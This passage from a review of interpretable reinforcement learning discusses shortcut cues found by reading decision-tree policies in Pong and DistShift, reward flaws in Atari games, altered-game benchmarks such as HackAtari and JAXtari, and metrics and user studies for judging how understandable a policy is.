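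Saliency maps of the neural agents had accurately highlighted the ball and both paddles, since the opponent did affect the agents' choices. But the highlighting looked like a sign of skill, because a viewer would expect a good player to watch the opponent in order to hit the ball past it. A remembered situation would probably have been no clearer, because the opponent is level with the ball in nearly every image from ordinary play. The tree was more informative because it showed which distance the agent compared with a threshold.

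However, only one kind of agent had a tree. The researchers used it to form a hypothesis about the neural agents and got their evidence from the altered games.

### Removing the opponent

To repair the SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents trained without expert help.

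The new agents also played well with the opponent hidden, but this is weak evidence that the flaw was fixed. They never receive the opponent's position, so the two versions of the game are identical to them. Their score in ordinary Pong is more informative, because it shows that an agent can win without seeing its opponent. The agent wins with steep shots that are hard to return, though it can't aim away from the opponent.

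Kohler and colleagues repaired a Pong program without retraining it. One of its six tests used the opponent's vertical position, and they replaced this with the ball's. The edited program did as well as before in ordinary Pong and no longer lost points when the opponent stopped moving. The swap probably worked because the two positions are nearly equal during normal play, so the old thresholds still suited the new feature. Kohler and colleagues already knew about the fault from the work on SCoBots, so this case shows only that a readable policy is easy to repair.

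### Symbols don't remove the correlation

In a symbolic state, the misleading cue is a named feature, but an agent can still rely on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff et al., 2025) compared neural agents that received the Pong screen in different forms. Some received ordinary pixels, others received images with everything except the objects blacked out, and another received a list of the objects' properties. All of these forms included the opponent. The table shows the agents' scores, which can range from −21 to 21.

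| Input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 21 | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Objects on a blank background | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Plain white boxes for objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate image for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agent with symbolic input did worst when the opponent changed, and removing the background made the image-based agents much more robust. The researchers suggest that this type of network gives more importance to things that are close together. The ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, so the network relies on the ball instead of the distant opponent. The results for some masks varied widely.

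This challenges the idea that symbols are needed to fix the Pong fault. But the masks don't reveal that there is a fault, and the researchers chose the altered games because the SCoBots study had already found one. The masks also didn't help consistently in other games. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, changing how the cars moved still caused a large drop in score.

The same correlation can mislead even a search for the game's true rules. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) used a program that searches for simple equations to describe how the values in a game's memory change. In Pong, it found that the opponent's vertical speed equaled the ball's. This is nearly always true and simpler than the real rule, which moves the opponent up or down depending on where the ball is. The researchers spotted the error because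 they knew the real rule. They suggest changing the ball's speed directly to see whether the opponent's rule changes with it.

### A tree that follows the wall

Marton and colleagues describe a similar case with SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly on reward. In a grid world called DistShift, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. SYMPOL solved the task consistently.

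The tree tests what is in the squares around the agent. The researchers read it and found that the agent had learned not to step into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall. In the training layout, this behavior leads it to the goal. The agent hadn't learned to look for the goal or find a way around the lava.

The researchers then moved the goal and the lava to random places, and the agent got stuck, as the tree suggested it would. Neural agents failed in the same way. The researchers fixed this by retraining with random layouts. The new tree avoids lava and walls, detects the goal and moves to it.

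DistShift was designed to test for this kind of fault, so Marton and colleagues had good reason to suspect one. Reading the tree still helped, because it showed what the agent had learned instead of the intended task. It also suggested that the layout needed to vary, although anyone who knew that the goal never moved might have tried varying it first.

### When the reward is at fault

Sometimes an agent fails at the intended task because the reward encourages something else. In *Kangaroo*, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The SCoBots trained without expert help learned to punch monkeys and didn't complete the level. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the baby, and the new agents completed the level every time.

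Anyone watching can see the agent stay on the bottom floor, so the tree wasn't essential for finding this fault. The Pong fault would have been much harder to notice by watching, because an agent tracking the opponent looks the same as one tracking the ball.

Fixing one fault can also create another. In the skiing game, the researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, to encourage the agent to pass between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. The researchers then added a reward for speed.

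### Altered Atari games

The altered versions of Pong belong to a larger collection, *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), which changes Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game is running. For example, while the ball is moving towards the agent, the software stops the Pong opponent by repeatedly resetting it to the position where it last hit the ball.

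The table shows some of the average scores for neural agents trained with PPO and for small groups of people, who practised only on the original games.

| Change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| *Freeway*: cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
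| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| *Kangaroo*: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Boxing: only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The third column of scores shows that PPO can learn to play Pong against the altered opponent, so the low score of −12.6 in the second column comes from what the agent learned in the original game. In *Kangaroo*, agents trained without enemies also scored 0, because they had no monkeys to punch and never found another way to earn points. The *Kangaroo* result is weaker evidence of a shortcut because it reflects a failure of exploration as well as of generalization.

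People didn't outperform the agents in every altered game. In Pong, they scored about the same as the PPO agent after the opponent changed, though they had scored much lower than it in the original game. The change to Boxing made the game harder for people too, so a drop in the agent's score there doesn't show that it had learned the wrong thing.

A larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), focused on changes that should make games easier. It tested people on 15 games with one change each. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game and the altered one for 15 minutes each. Their scores rose in 13 games and fell in *Bank Heist* and *Ms. Pac-Man*.

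Most of the neural agents did much worse in the altered games. IMPALA, the most robust neural algorithm, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. But the researchers chose changes that most agents were already known to handle badly, so these results can't show how common such failures are. In a broader set of about 30 changes to 17 games, every type of agent still did worse overall.

SCoBots with decision trees had the smallest overall drop in the broader set, about 20%. In the set of 15, they lost less than 30% in nine games. Changes in colour hardly affected agents that received objects instead of pixels, but most changes to how a game works still caused large drops. A readable policy can therefore fail in the same way as a neural one unless someone reads and corrects it.

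Altering a game can reveal a fault without any explanation of the agent's policy, but a lower score doesn't show what the agent was relying on. There are also many possible changes to try, and by 2025 HackAtari had more than 224 of them, in over 33 games. By reading the Pong tree, the researchers found that the agent was relying on the opponent's paddle, so they knew what to remove.

Testing many changes has since become much faster. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors. Training an agent on 100 million steps takes less than an hour from pixels and less than 17 minutes from objects. Researchers can also edit the rules directly, for example to move the ladders in *Kangaroo*, which HackAtari can't do. PPO agents trained on 15 of the original games did worse under most of the changes, including some that made the games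 easier.

The researchers warn that some changes are unfair tests because they alter the goal, the difficulty or the best policy. The researchers recommend reporting changes to appearance, game rules and rewards separately, and distinguishing changes that make a game easier from those that make it harder.

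## Measuring how understandable a policy is

The researchers who found the Pong and DistShift faults by reading trees had built the agents and knew the games well. Someone else might have noticed nothing in the same trees. A claim that a policy is interpretable therefore needs a test, and many papers make the claim without one. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a proof that small oblique trees can solve certain mazes perfectly. The researchers who proved this concluded that mazes needn't involve a trade-off between interpretability and performance, but they didn't check whether anyone can understand such a tree.

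Other papers count nodes, as Bastani and colleagues did for VIPER's trees. Node counts give a rough ranking of trees, but they can't be used to compare a tree with a formula or a network. They can also mislead when comparing trees, because each action depends on only one path through the tree.

### Working out one action and reading the whole policy

Simulatability, or how easily a person can follow a policy, covers both the effort of working out the action in a given state and the effort of reading the entire policy.

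A policy's total size and the work needed to compute one action can rank policies differently. Suppose a decision tree for the paddle game has ten full levels of tests. Choosing an action takes ten comparisons, but the whole tree has 1,023 tests. A network with five inputs, two layers of four units and three outputs has only 59 adjustable numbers, so it is much shorter to read, but every action depends on all 59 and takes 48 multiplications. Someone might also read all 59 numbers without understanding the policy.

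### Scoring 40,000 policies

Kohler and colleagues measured both sides without human readers:

1. They took trained neural agents for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games with lists of objects.
2. They copied these teachers into linear policies, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small networks, using behaviour cloning, DAgger and VIPER's weighted version of it. Many repetitions produced about 40,000 policies, 35,000 of them for the control problems.
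3. They rewrote policies as plain Python programs that carry out one simple operation after another.
4. They ran the programs on the same processors and recorded the time per action and the program's size in bytes.

One of the linear policies, for the mountain car, calculates three numbers and takes the action with the highest:

- left: 0.969 · position − 30.830 · velocity + 0.575
- no acceleration: −0.205 · position + 22.592 · velocity − 0.63
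- right: −0.763 · position + 8.237 · velocity + 0.054

At position −0.5 with a velocity of 0.03, the results are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the car accelerates to the right. At the same position with a velocity of −0.03, "left" has the highest result.

The rewriting in step 3 was necessary. When the researchers ran the policies as ordinary library code, policies of the same type got almost the same scores regardless of size.

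On the control problems, trees took less time per action than networks. But a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy offered the best trade-off between reward and simplicity on every task. A small network did best in lunar landing, and a tree did best in Pong.

Simpler policies didn't always earn less reward. Lunar landing policies could become simpler up to a point without scoring lower, and in Pong, only policies below a certain complexity solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that keeping a policy simple can help it generalize.

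Across all the tasks, the number of features in the state best predicted how simple a good policy could be. None of the copied policies solved *Seaquest*, whose state has 180 features. But the researchers ran only DAgger and its weighted version on each Atari game, five times each, and their largest trees had about 128 nodes. A larger tree, or one trained directly on reward, might still solve *Seaquest*.

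The researchers also checked their scores against the time it takes to verify a policy. For each task, they generated 500 random questions, such as whether any state with the lander near the ground makes it push downwards. They timed the cases where the answer was no. For networks, verification time rose roughly exponentially as the scores got worse.

This test excluded trees because they need different verification software, which makes verification times hard to compare. The result therefore supports using the scores to rank networks, but not to compare a network with a tree.

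### Does running time stand in for human effort?

Running time is only a rough guide to how understandable a policy is, and it probably understates how much easier a tree is to follow. A processor needs about as long to multiply −30.830 by 0.03 as to check whether 0.03 is greater than 0, but a person can do the check at a glance and may need a calculator for the multiplication.

Neither score reflects what the features mean. Qian and colleagues' *Ms. Pac-Man* tree, which has nameless features, would score about the same as a tree of the same shape that tested the distance to the nearest ghost. Clear names could make the size score worse, because "ball_position" takes up more bytes than "s[0]".

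Kohler and colleagues say their scores lead to similar conclusions to those of user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models made of equations. But the studies they cite tested classifiers, not agents. Having two scores also makes agreement easy to find, because the time score favors the tree and the size score favors a compact network, so one of them will match whichever people prefer. It would be more convincing to give people the same programs to work through, then compare their times and mistakes with the scores.

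The scores are still useful for comparing policies of the same type with the same features. Ringer and Tokic, for example, rely on the size measure when they call their pruned trees "quantitatively interpretable".

### Language models as stand-in readers

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, replaced the human reader with GPT-4. Their method, LINT, works as follows:

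1. One copy of the model reads a program and explains it in everyday language, without going line by line.
2. A second copy checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first copy writes a new explanation.
3. A third copy sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the program. It gets five attempts.
4. The score is how closely the best attempt behaves like the original.

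The rule against line-by-line explanations matters because the first copy could otherwise dictate a neural network's weights, and the third could rebuild the network without either copy understanding it.

The first test used ten short programs for tasks such as sorting and calculating factorials. GPT-4 rebuilt all of them but none of the deliberately unreadable versions, which came from a contest for obscure code.

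They then tested policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and train units to fight. They made these programs harder to read by adding lines that have no effect on play. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original.

| Version | Computer-generated policies | Human-written policies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5% | 98% |
| Some useless lines | 86.6% | 92% |
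| More useless lines | 73.2% | 85% |

A different program picked at random from the computer-generated set matched the original 73.3% of the time, so a score of 73% is no better than a random guess from that set. With the most useless lines, the explanation was no more help than such a guess.

The main weakness is that a language model isn't a typical reader. Bashir and colleagues point out that it may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner, or less knowledge of an unusual programming language than the engineer who uses it. Newer models could probably rebuild some of the programs that GPT-4 couldn't, which would raise the scores without making the programs any easier for people to understand. The researchers also assumed, without testing it, that useless lines make a program harder for people to understand. They still regard user studies as the gold standard.

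### Descriptions and predictions

User studies are uncommon. Milani and colleagues found them in 12 of the 49 papers in their 2022 survey and in 16 of the 74 in the 2024 version. They also warn that some studies measure only whether people find an explanation useful, which doesn't show whether it is accurate or helps them understand the agent.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the more thorough studies, with 124 participants who had never taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of the objects on a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged.

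The researchers divided participants into four groups. One saw only the game, one also saw saliency maps, and one saw bars that split each Q-value into six kinds of future reward, such as damage to enemy forts. The last group saw both maps and bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

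The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. Across all participants, seeing the reward bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), but the effect of seeing saliency maps was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.086).

Reward bars and saliency maps also helped people notice different things. The agent greatly overestimated how many points it would lose by hitting its allies. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit them, and its Q-values still included those losses. Only eight participants noticed this error, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Another 15 noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps.

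The prediction results were less encouraging, as no group improved over the 14 decisions. In three of those decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues conclude that some participants had more information than they could use. Describing an agent well and predicting it well are therefore different skills, and a study that measures only one may miss a problem with the other.

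People can pass some tests without learning anything about the agent. Iyer and colleagues found that people could match object saliency maps to the game scenes they came from, but participants could have done this by recognising the same shapes in both pictures. Greydanus and colleagues' survey about planted clues was harder, because students had to judge which agent had the better strategy.

### Confidence and accuracy

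*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 100 people tried to identify an agent's goal. The researchers trained four *Ms. Pac-Man* agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Each question showed a game situation with an explanation, and participants chose one of the four goals. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table also shows how participants rated each explanation, from 1 to 5.

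| Explanation | Correct | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although they did little better than guessing with it. When they felt very confident after reading the description, they were right only 21% of the time. They rated the reward forecast lowest but were second most accurate with it, mostly because negative rewards revealed which agent was trying to die.

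When participants saw SARFA's maps and were asked about the agent's goal, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. But SARFA explains a single action, so questions about goals put it at a disadvantage. Its maps did help in Puri and colleagues' chess study, which asked participants which move to make. Together, these results suggest that an explanation needs to suit the question.

The videos resemble the remembered situations in a sparse kernel model, but they also show what happened next. This may be why the videos worked so well, so we can't conclude that still snapshots would help. Towers and colleagues also report that some participants found the instructions confusing, which may have lowered all the scores.

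### The same policy as a tree, a program and a text

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) tested whether the format of a policy matters when its content stays the same. Their policy drove a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. Each of 231 participants received an explanation of it in one of four forms: a decision tree, a program of if-else statements, plain text, or simplified text with clearer formatting. Participants watched short videos and predicted what the car would do next, first without the explanation and then with it.

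People who saw the tree answered significantly more questions correctly than people who saw either text. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and found the program hardest to use. People with little background in computer science gained more from the simplified text, relative to the tree and program, than more experienced people did.

This is direct evidence that how much people like an explanation can differ from how well they can use it. It also shows a limit of Kohler and colleagues' scores. Their method turns every tree into a program, so a tree diagram and the equivalent if-else program would get the same score, even though people found the tree easier to use.

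The policy had a depth of only three, and Tambwekar and Gombolay chose it from a set of human-written policies. The study therefore shows how well people can read a small, sensible tree, but not whether they could read one that an agent had learned.

Recent studies of readable policies leave much of this unsettled. Qian and colleagues also had participants rate their trust in the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree, but showed them no other kind of model and left comparisons between model types to future work. Vamshi and Yang compared prototypes only against a condition with no explanation.

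In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, participants preferred decision trees to explanations based on probabilities or on what would have changed the advice. The researchers note that this is only a preference, and that whether trees improve understanding or clinical performance still needs to be tested.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call for measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault, alongside their opinions. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, is a useful model for such tests, though the explanations were demonstrations of a robot's behaviour. Participants predicted the robot's route in places they hadn't seen. The study also looked at how well they remembered the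 policy over time, and found that correcting wrong demonstrations and explaining their reasoning helped.

### Comparisons that are still missing

These studies compare only one of the six possible pairs of families, decision trees and symbolic programs. None of them gives people explanations from both families in any of the following pairs, for the same agent and with the same question:

- decision trees and saliency maps
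- decision trees and sparse kernel models
- symbolic policies and saliency maps
- symbolic policies and sparse kernel models
- saliency maps and sparse kernel models

Claims that one of these families is easier to understand than another therefore rest on separate studies with different agents, tasks and participants, or on scores such as running time.

Comparing decision trees with saliency maps is difficult because the tree often replaces the neural agent that the map would explain. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a small tree to control the paddle in a game like Pong. They could show one group the tree, a second the same policy as logical rules, a third a saliency map made by changing the tree's inputs, and a fourth snapshots from a kernel model fitted to the tree's Q-values. Participants could then predict what the paddle will do if the ball drifts left, and say whether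 it ever lets through a ball it could have caught. This would be a fair test of the four formats, but only for a policy simple enough to fit in a small tree.
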